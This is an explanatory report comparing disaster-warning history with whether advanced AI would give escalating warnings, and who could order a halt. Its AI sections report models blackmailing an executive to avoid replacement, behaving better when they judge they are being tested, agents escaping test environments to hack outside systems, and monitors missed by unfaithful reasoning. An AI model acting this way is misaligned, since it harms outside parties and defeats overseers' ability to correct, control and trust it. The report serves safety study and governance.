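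Governments had already started to act. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in March 1985, two months before the British report, countries signed a framework treaty at Vienna. In September 1987, while scientists were still collecting the evidence that CFCs had caused the hole, the Montreal Protocol committed its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to phase out the main CFCs and created a fund to help poorer countries switch.

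None of the four conditions fully held at the start of the ozone case. Manufacturers could easily replace the CFCs in spray cans, but they did not yet have good substitutes for many other uses. People had no earlier ozone disaster to remember. No global body could order a factory to stop, but governments could regulate their own producers, and a few large companies made most of the CFCs. Ozone gets half a point each for signals, ownership and cost, and its total of 1.5 is lower than that of any of the six successes.

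The treaty worked partly because governments didn't have to settle everything at once. They started with the easier cuts and agreed to review the science regularly, so they could tighten the limits as the evidence grew and substitutes improved. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made it less attractive to leave the cuts to others.

The response came early enough to prevent most of the harm, but too late to prevent the ozone hole. In a NASA simulation in which CFC production kept growing, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

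### Rival explanations

Longer notice did not go with better results, though lead time is the most obvious alternative explanation because nobody can act on a warning that comes too late. The villagers of Langi had eight minutes and escaped. Results were worse at Camp Mystic, where people had more than an hour and a half, in the towns along the Poyo, which had nearly eleven hours after the red warning, and in the Irrawaddy delta, which reportedly had two days. In Valencia, officials used all the available time before most residents received any warning.

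Being able to see a hazard seems to matter most when thousands of households have to decide for themselves, and less when a few specialists and officials can act for everyone. A visible hazard persuades people quickly, as the ash clouds at Pinatubo did, and the lack of one could help explain why people in dry streets in Valencia did not move. But governments acted on a virus, the Year 2000 computer problem and the thinning ozone layer, though people could not see any of them.

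Trust helps only if the instructions are good. Taiwan's health minister had wide support and gave sound advice. At Camp Mystic, counsellors who followed the written plan kept their campers in the most dangerous place, while some who disobeyed it got their campers out.

State capacity, meaning a government's money, staff and ability to carry out its decisions, clearly saves lives over the long run, and richer places tend to lose fewer people to cyclones. But it does not fully explain which warnings succeeded. Spain and the United States have far more of it than Bangladesh, and people on Simeulue protected themselves without any help from the state. Canada, a rich country, prepared poorly for the next epidemic after Toronto's SARS outbreak.

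A nearby refuge may be close to necessary when people have to flee. Simeulue had hills and Bangladesh built shelters, while the people in the path of Cyclone Nargis had neither. This condition overlaps with the one that protective action be easy, since a family with no refuge nearby can't easily protect itself. A refuge wasn't enough in Texas, where high ground was minutes away, and the condition doesn't apply to computer faults.

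Another possible explanation is that successful responders had settled and practised the decision beforehand, so whoever first learned of the danger could act without waiting for a superior. The families on Simeulue, the volunteers in Bangladesh and the inspectors in Taiwan had prepared this way, and Camp Mystic had not. The explanation fits Haicheng and Pinatubo less well, because much of the response there was improvised. It was also drawn from these cases, so they can't test it. A proper test would rate places before the next disaster. For instance, researchers could phone the emergency coordinators of a hundred flood-prone counties at 3 a.m., record who answers, and then compare how those counties respond when a flood comes.

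## Would dangerous AI give escalating signals?

Emergency coordinators can help only if someone has noticed that the river is rising. Floods, storms and volcanic eruptions usually have warning signs, and people have learned to recognise many of them. Researchers disagree about whether an advanced AI system would show any sign before a catastrophe, and whether anyone would recognise it.

A useful precursor has to meet four requirements. It has to share a cause with the harm, unlike the changes in Liaoning's wells that came from irrigation. People have to be able to observe it. They also have to be able to tell it from harmless variation, since a sign that is as common in quiet years as before a disaster has no predictive value. Finally, it has to come early enough for protective action. Pinatubo's gas and earthquakes met all four in 1991, but many volcanoes are harder to interpret.

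### How often volcanoes give notice

Volcanic unrest is a worrying departure from a volcano's normal behaviour, such as more earthquakes, more gas or swelling ground. *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013) collects reports of unrest at 228 volcanoes between January 2000 and July 2011.

| Type of volcano | Share with unrest that went on to erupt | Median unrest before eruption |
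|---|---|---|
| Stratovolcano (a steep cone) | About half | 35 days |
| Large caldera (a collapsed basin) | About half | About twice as long |
| Shield (broad, with runny lava) | 78% | 137 days |
| Complex (several vents or domes) | A minority | 2 days |

The figures for shield and complex volcanoes are rough, because the durations come from only seven shield volcanoes and three complex ones. Observers are also less likely to report unrest that doesn't lead to an eruption, so the true share of unrest that ends in eruption is probably lower. Even so, unrest is a strong signal by the standard of the Vesuvius calculation, in which a 10% chance of eruption justified leaving. It is harder to tell when an eruption will come. Unrest at Rabaul in Papua New Guinea cost more than $22 million between 1983 and 1985, but the volcano didn't erupt until ten years later.

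People also often fail to raise the alarm before an eruption. *Defining the Pre-Eruptive States of Active Volcanoes for Improving Eruption Forecasting* (2022) cites a finding that alerts came too late or not at all for about 80% of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013. Observatories did better before large eruptions and where they had more instruments. They raised the alert beforehand for 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with only one or two seismometers nearby, and for 43% at volcanoes with three or four seismometers and other good equipment. Many of the missed eruptions were small, and some threatened nobody. But the higher rate at better-equipped volcanoes suggests that many volcanoes gave signals that nobody had the instruments to detect.

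Scientists detected signals from Mount Ontake, a popular hiking destination in central Japan, before it erupted in 2014. On 10 and 11 September, the Japan Meteorological Agency recorded more earthquakes there than on any day since a small eruption in 2007. It found no swelling of the ground and no tremor, the continuous shaking that moving fluid can cause, so it left the alert at Level 1, the lowest. The mountain erupted at 11.52 a.m. on 27 September, a clear Saturday with many hikers near the summit. According to ESKP's *Dangerous water vapour*, tremor had begun only 11 minutes earlier, and tremor alone doesn't reliably predict an eruption. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Looking Back on the Mount Ontake Eruption* records that the agency raised the alert to Level 3 at 12.36 p.m., 44 minutes after the eruption began.

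The eruption left 58 people dead and five missing. Victims' families sued, and a district court dismissed their claim in 2022. It found that officials had given too little weight to the September data, but thought restrictions would have come too late anyway. Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths* (2024) reports that the higher court also dismissed the claim but overturned the finding of negligence. The courts disagreed about how officials should have interpreted the earthquakes in the two weeks they had, even though the judges had years to study the records.

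The earthquakes came early enough for an evacuation but were ambiguous. The tremor was a clearer warning, but it began only eleven minutes before the eruption, too late to evacuate the mountain. An automatic siren could still have sent some hikers into the mountain huts, which might have helped because flying rocks caused most of the deaths.

Some volcanoes have no eruption record to compare new activity with. *What is the probability of unexpected eruptions from potentially active volcanoes*, by Burgos, Jenkins and colleagues, counts 101 volcanoes that since 1900 have produced their first known eruption of the past 11,700 years. These eruptions often surprise people because nobody was monitoring the volcano. Researchers can monitor a new AI model closely, but they also lack a record to compare it with. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody knows how one would behave beforehand.

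### The case for expecting warning shots

In writing about AI, a warning shot is a smaller failure that reveals a danger before its worst version occurs. It is an event, so someone still has to interpret it and warn others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests candidates including a small disaster, an AI system that slowly gathers resources on its own, and one that attempts something harmful and fails. It also includes systems that are simply very capable, for instance in areas that matter to national security.

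The argument that such events will come in time has three premises: capabilities grow gradually, weaker systems fail before stronger ones, and people notice and understand the failures.

There is good evidence that AI capabilities have grown gradually. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A trend like this lets people estimate when models will be able to do something dangerous, but not whether a model will do it.

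Weaker systems could plausibly fail first, because a less capable system that attempted something harmful would be more likely to bungle it. Developers also replace their models often, so a model whose successor might not share its aims could have a reason to act before it was ready. But a weak system's failures are precursors only if they share a cause with the later harm. A chatbot invents a legal case because it can't tell the true answer from a plausible one, and a developer who fixed that would learn little about a more capable system that knew the truth and concealed it.

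Understanding an AI failure is harder still. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Maybe". After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could work out what had gone wrong, and six of the seven spacecraft later sent to land on the moon got there. American air-crash investigators know enough about aircraft to keep fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. AI developers are in a weaker position because they train a model rather than design each part of it. They can often train it until an unwanted behaviour stops without learning what caused it, so the danger may remain after the warning sign has gone.

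### The argument over a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) doubted that any sign would settle in time whether to start preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. He was replying to researchers who thought AGI was too far off to prepare for and seemed to expect a clear sign when the time came.

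The essay draws on a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people don't want to look frightened, so they stay calm and take each other's calm as reassurance. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would produce plenty of warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people could always argue about what each new achievement meant.

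Experts have failed to foresee new technology shortly before it arrived. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away, and he helped achieve it two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years later. At an AI conference, Yudkowsky asked panelists who thought AGI was far off to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named tasks. A few months later, a breakthrough brought one of those tasks, a test of common-sense reading, much closer.

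A reader's comment on the essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the 1 appears. If the last breakthrough needed for AGI comes like that, the expected wait never gets shorter and there is no precursor to find. This is a fair model of a single unpredictable insight, but it fits badly with the steady trend that METR measured, in which each year's results helped predict the next year's.

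In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Grace accepts that people hide their fear, but doubts that fire alarms fix this or that anyone is waiting for one. In a televised rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly been unwilling to leave their meals. Grace suggests that alarms help mainly by giving a cautious person something objective to point to. She thinks concern usually grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others. One reader's summary of the essay calls the idea of an alarm "too discrete".

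Later events support Grace on how concern spreads. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, although no single event had proved the danger. Yudkowsky has been right that the signs stay arguable. He said scientists were waiting for signs such as an AI that seemed intelligent in conversation. Chatbots now seem intelligent in conversation, and people still disagree about what that means. But people can act on arguable signs, as PHIVOLCS did when it recommended the first evacuation at Pinatubo without knowing whether the volcano would erupt.

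### A system that behaves well until it need not

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a volcano, might behave differently because it is being monitored. If its aims conflict with those of its developers and it shows this while it is weak, they will retrain it or shut it down, so good behaviour serves its aims until nobody can stop it. Bostrom called the change in behaviour at that point a "treacherous turn". On this account, the signals become more reassuring as the danger grows, because every month of good behaviour gives people more reason to trust the system and give it more power.

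The strategy is hard to carry out. The system would have to judge when it was strong enough, and an early system might get this wrong. It would also have to behave consistently in millions of conversations and tests, any of which could expose it. If Bostrom is right, warning shots are still possible, but they would probably come from systems that made mistakes, and a clumsy attempt might look like an ordinary software fault.

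Tests have already found misbehaviour of this general kind. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers by giving them access to email in an invented company. Some models threatened to reveal an executive's affair after learning that he planned to replace them. The researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid replacement, so the rates don't show how often this would happen in a real office. Still, the tests did what a precursor should by showing, well before anyone was harmed, that models could behave this way.

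One result from that study makes tests harder to trust. In a version where Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real, it used blackmail 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test.

If newer models recognise more tests as tests, good results will become harder to interpret. A model that takes fewer improper actions in simulated office work than its predecessor may have improved, or it may have recognised more of the simulations. Recognising a test weakens the evidence the test provides, but it is not evidence of a hidden aim, since tests often look artificial.

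Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous and that safe models pass a test 95% of the time.

| | Chance the model is dangerous if it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models pass 20% of the time | 2% | 64% |
| Dangerous models recognise the test and pass 90% of the time | 9.5% | 18% |

When dangerous models can't recognise a test, a pass is reassuring and a failure is alarming. But a pass barely changes the estimate of danger if those models can recognise the test. Evaluators can still observe the result in time to act, but it no longer distinguishes danger from harmless variation.

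Scientists at Pinatubo had a similar problem with earthquakes, which fitted several explanations, until they measured the gas. Researchers trying to read a model's internal activity hope to find an equivalent measurement that doesn't depend on the model's outward behavior. Nobody can yet rely on such readings to rule out a hidden aim.

### Sudden jumps and Claude Mythos Preview

Even if an AI's abilities grow smoothly, their effects may not. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model completes each with the same probability, independently of the others. At 80% a step, the whole attack works about 1% of the time (0.8 to the twentieth power). At 90% it works 12% of the time, and at 99% it works 82% of the time. Completed attacks would be rare for a long while and then rise suddenly, but an observer who measured the individual steps would see the rise coming.

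On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models, and released it only to selected organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing such abilities since 2023. Mythos Preview completed the entire attack on one of AISI's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it once. Yet AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

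*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, tried to measure the size of the step by combining about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of the ability to exploit known software flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A security team that relied on the trend would have expected a model this capable around November, but it arrived in April. The trend was therefore a useful precursor, but a team that planned to use all the lead time it implied would not have been ready.

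Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding unknown flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, so people were also searching much harder, as they were in Liaoning after June 1974. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

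Reactions to the model were divided, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected the announcement was "overhyped". In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model was on trend given its size and the time since earlier models, but still found its hacking ability frightening. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox saw a dangerous threshold effect.

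Some of the disagreement arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview, and the earlier one was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to separate the best models, much as a seismograph that has gone off the scale can't show which of two earthquakes was stronger. Newer, harder benchmarks revealed the gap within about two months.

The signals had been escalating for more than a year by then. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025, and that another Claude model made a notable jump in February 2026. So for hacking, there has been a precursor that meets the requirements fairly well. It comes from the same ability that would do the harm, researchers can measure it, and it gave some notice.

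### Which dangers come in small sizes

Hacking may be an unusually favourable case for useful precursors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four areas of serious risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The table rates how likely each of these, and ordinary accidents, is to give useful precursors. The ratings are judgements.

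| Risk | Small failures share its cause | People can see them | They stand out from harmless variation | They leave time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking with AI | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Some, though less as models improve |
| Biological attack with AI | Partly | Seldom | Seldom | Perhaps none after a first success |
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | Partly | Seldom | Probably |
| Accidents in ordinary use | Yes | Mostly | Often | Usually |
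| Deliberate, concealed failure | Perhaps not | Only if the system errs | Seldom | Perhaps none |

Criminals attack computers constantly and at every scale, so if AI makes them more capable, the effects should appear in small thefts before they appear in a national emergency. Accidents are similar. If a hospital's AI system sometimes recommends the wrong dose, the fault will probably injure a few patients before it injures thousands, unless every hospital installs the system on the same day.

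A biological attack need not start small, because a single release of a contagious pathogen could cause a pandemic. The useful warning signs are measurements of what models can help people do, rather than earlier attacks. Manipulation, by contrast, could grow so slowly that people never notice the change. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* calls this "frog boiling" and argues that an event is more likely to change minds if it is early enough, sudden, unexpected and vivid.

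For a concealed failure, most candidate warning shots are signs of ability rather than intention. A very capable system shows that a catastrophe is possible, as old deposits around Pinatubo showed that a large eruption was possible. A system that tried to escape human control and failed would be much closer to a foreshock, but people might be able to identify it as a warning only afterwards, as with a foreshock. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* adds that there may be a point after which nobody can reverse the outcome, and that people could pass it without noticing, while life still seemed to be going well. A warning shot after that point would come too late to help, as Ontake's alert at 12.36 did.

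### Alarm or habit

Early failures can frighten people into action or convince them that such failures are harmless, and NASA has responded in both ways. It redesigned the Apollo spacecraft after a 1967 fire killed three astronauts. In the 1980s, its engineers found that hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several flights. The shuttle returned safely each time, and managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. In January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

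The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* predicts that the same will happen with AI, and that investigators will find plenty of warning shots after an accident which people had reasons to ignore and which had led to nothing bad at the time. The two NASA cases suggest that deaths prompt change more reliably than near misses do. Test results may therefore not be enough to bring about change, since tests are designed so that nobody gets hurt.

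*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* is more hopeful about shocks and gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shook the United States. The launch led to the creation of NASA and more money for science, but it did so by making Americans race harder, which is not the response most people who hope for an AI warning shot have in mind.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this possibility as a race between AI developers. A simplified version shows the logic. Let V be the advantage of finishing first, D the loss that everyone suffers if the winner's system causes a disaster, and s the chance that a developer's system is safe. A developer who finishes first expects V − (1 − s_self)D, and one who lets a rival win expects −(1 − s_rival)D. The benefit of finishing first is therefore

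V + D(s_self − s_rival)

If a developer thinks its own system and its rival's are equally safe, D cancels out, so a warning shot that makes disaster look worse doesn't change its incentive to race. If it thinks its own system is safer, a larger D gives it more reason to hurry. Rivals can each believe their own system is safer, so a frightening accident could speed up both. This comparison leaves out the possibility that neither builds the system, which an enforceable agreement would offer. In the full model, a severe enough event can also change the race if it leads governments to make developers liable for the harm or to share out the winner's gains.

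Whether small incidents cause alarm or come to seem normal may also depend on whether anyone counts them together. A company can reasonably dismiss one odd failure, as PHIVOLCS dismissed the first report from Pinatubo, but someone who saw the same failure at thirty companies could not. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to EU rules for financial firms, under which computer incidents with the same root cause count together towards the threshold for a major incident. It also draws on other fields for ways to report near misses and to trigger a response before any harm occurs.

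A count of AI incidents would need correcting for how much people use AI. If incidents doubled while use tripled, the rate would have fallen by a third. Tracking how serious the incidents were would also help. At Haicheng, an unusually large share of the foreshocks were strong, which a simple count would not have shown.

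## Who would own the response to an AI warning, and what would acting cost?

Counting AI incidents carefully would help only if someone were responsible for acting on the count. That responsibility now falls mostly to the companies that build the models. They write the danger scale, decide where each model belongs on it, and bear the cost of any delay.

### Thresholds as alert levels

AI developers already have something like Pinatubo's alert scale, in the form of capability thresholds. Each threshold describes in advance a dangerous capability that a model might develop and the safeguards its developer must have ready by then. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggested that companies set such thresholds and be prepared to pause if the safeguards weren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later found capability thresholds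 in the policies of nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also cover its development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

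| | Pinatubo, 1991 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What a level describes | How close an eruption might be | What a model can do |
| Who decides | The director of PHIVOLCS | Company leaders, advised by senior staff |
| Who takes protective action | Governors, mayors and base commanders | The same company |
| Who checks | Anyone could watch the mountain | A board committee and some outside testers |

OpenAI's leaders have one advantage over PHIVOLCS because they can carry out their own decisions, while PHIVOLCS could only recommend evacuations. But OpenAI's scale serves a different purpose from Pinatubo's alert levels, which signalled when people should leave and were meant to rise and fall with the danger. OpenAI's ratings mostly go up, because a model's abilities don't fade as a volcano's unrest does, and its successor can usually do more.

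By November 2026, OpenAI had released its GPT-6.2 models, which had Critical ratings for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's framework allows this if the company's leaders think the safeguards are good enough. But a hospital or a bank can't tell from the rating whether to act. Residents around Pinatubo had the same difficulty in 1992, when the alert stayed at Level 5 for months though they could see no eruption.

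Developers also write their own thresholds. METR notes that xAI's policy, unlike most others, relies heavily on benchmark scores, so a level at one company may not match the nearest level at another.

### Who can order a halt

The best example of clear ownership is the set of rules OpenAI adopted after July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or test. This reverses the burden of proof at Armero, where officials wanted clear evidence of danger before they would act.

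OpenAI has since automated part of the decision. EconoTimes reports that work now pauses automatically if a research model reaches the internet, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The output also stops if that system fails. In Kerr County, by contrast, nobody was covering for the emergency coordinator while he was ill and asleep.

These rules cover a model that misbehaves during training. They don't settle who should act if tests suggest that a whole generation of models is too dangerous to build, a decision only the company's leaders can make. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If so, the warnings reached the people responsible for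 responding, but that wasn't enough to make them act. The monitors may also miss problems because they rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which Fortune notes doesn't always accurately reflect its aims.

### Legal duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. It says that OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The two documents overlap, but staff still have two sets of definitions to keep in mind.

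California's act, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. As passed, the act counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or injury, so many near misses would go unreported. It does also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

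The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It also lets the European Commission make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission is the nearest thing to a public authority that can order a halt. But withdrawing a product from the market does not affect a model that is still in training and unavailable outside the company.

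On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The suit alleges at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*) and of making deceptive safety claims (AP, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). No court has ruled on the allegations. The suit rests on public nuisance law and an unfair competition law, both much older than frontier AI, perhaps because the newer act covers so few incidents that hurt nobody. On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

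### The White House accord

At the federal level, the main instrument is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers a company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

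The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by that date how they will introduce the internal controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

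Deadlines helped get computers repaired before 2000, so these dates are an improvement. But Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. Another problem is that the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar problem in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, where audits depend on earlier steps that the blueprint doesn't state.

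It isn't clear who in government would act on a bad audit. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is one of his deputies. Curi writes in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) that the task force has to reconcile bitterly divided Cabinet factions. In September a coalition was still asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The accord gives none of these officials the power to stop a training run.

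### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September 2026 an agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to contact a public chatbot on the live internet. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's monitors noticed, and the company stopped that training run. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It would resume once it had checked that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

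OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, as summarised by EconoTimes, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The full pause may have been shorter than 11 days, because it began after the first run stopped. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. That disclosure may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI attributed the pause to the network gap.

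OpenAI acted on a near miss when it stopped some of its most valuable work because of what might have happened next, although nobody is known to have been hurt. The near miss was easy to interpret because OpenAI had written down that its case for safety "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", so the staff knew which assumption had failed and what to repair. A suspicion that a model was hiding its aims would be much harder to settle, and a pause to investigate it could drag on as the evacuation of Guadeloupe did.

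OpenAI alone decided when to pause and when to resume. This was its second pause in three months, so it had good reason to be careful, but no outsider had the authority to say that it had resumed too soon.

### Substitutes for a precedent

Taiwan and Odisha built their institutions after people had died, and Odisha did so only after a second catastrophic cyclone. No AI catastrophe has yet given anyone the same reason to act, so institutions may have to rely on near misses, exercises and disasters in other fields.

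Near misses have had some effect. Mascellino connects the accord's wording about models that hack into systems with disclosures by three of the companies that signed it, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The accord came about two months after the Hugging Face attack, which is quick for disaster policy. However, it is only a promise, and people learn from a near miss mainly about the danger they escaped. People on the coast of Bangladesh learned from Bhola to fear cyclones in autumn, but the 1991 cyclone came in April. The accord also mentions biological and chemical threats, but no incident has tested anyone's readiness for those.

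People can't learn from a near miss they never hear about. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI employees can now propose incidents for public disclosure, and that disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff that also recommends safeguards. If California's figure of 80 undisclosed incidents is even roughly right, other developers missed many chances to check for the same faults.

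Exercises can supply some of the missing experience. OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break out of their test environments, much as engineers set clocks forward before 2000 to see what would fail. This tests the barriers but not the people who would have to respond to a warning. A drill could test them by giving a company's leaders an ambiguous alert at night, during an expensive training run, to see whether they would stop the run. The drill would take a few hours of their time.

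The third substitute is to borrow methods from industries that have already had disasters. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers prepare a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. It treats a full safety case as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) works through an example that covers help with weapons of mass destruction and models that only appear aligned with their developers' aims.

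The habit of writing down assumptions transfers well to AI, as OpenAI's pause showed, but failure records don't. An aircraft engineer can look up how often a part has failed, while nobody has such a record for an AI system's concealed aims. Maurice Krafft's film could stand in for memories of an eruption at Pinatubo because flows of hot ash behave much the same on different volcanoes. A plane crash may have much less in common with an AI catastrophe than one eruption has with another.

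### What a pause costs

Under the cost-loss rule, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of harm, p, is greater than C/(eL), where C is the cost of the pause, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and e is the share of the expected loss that the pause removes. A pause does little by itself, so e depends on what the developer does with the time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a short pause costs a company $500 million. Idle staff and delayed work account for $100 million, and the other $400 million is business lost to rivals. An accident would cause $50 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $5 billion through lawsuits and lost customers. The pause would halve the expected harm.

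| Situation | Cost that the company counts | Harm that the company counts | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pauses alone | $500 million | $5 billion | 20% |
| Its rivals pause too | $100 million | $5 billion | 4% |
| It pauses alone but is liable for all the harm | $500 million | $50 billion | 2% |
| Its rivals pause too and it is liable for all the harm | $100 million | $50 billion | 0.4% |

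The last row is closest to the threshold for society as a whole, because business that moves to a rival is transferred rather than lost, though the row ignores what customers lose by waiting. A company deciding alone would keep going at a 10% chance of the accident, although society would want it to stop at less than 1%. A pause that costs society little can therefore be too expensive for the one company that could order it.

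Shared rules would remove much of that difference. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and suggests thresholds that every developer would have to pass before going further. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the thresholds should be or how a developer would pass them. The argument could still be right even though OpenAI would benefit from rules that also slowed its rivals.

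The larger obstacle is that the rivals are in more than one country. Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI dangers and then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. A rule that bound only American companies would still leave them afraid of losing business to Chinese ones.

People also disagree far more about the probability of an AI catastrophe than the experts on any volcano did about an eruption. Condon reports that Trump thinks AI fears are overblown, while Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Suppose all the leading developers paused for a month at a cost of $20 billion, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. To justify its cost, the pause would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least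 0.2 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would need to believe only that a month of safety work would remove a fiftieth of the danger, but at 0.1% the pause wouldn't be worth it even if it removed all of the danger.

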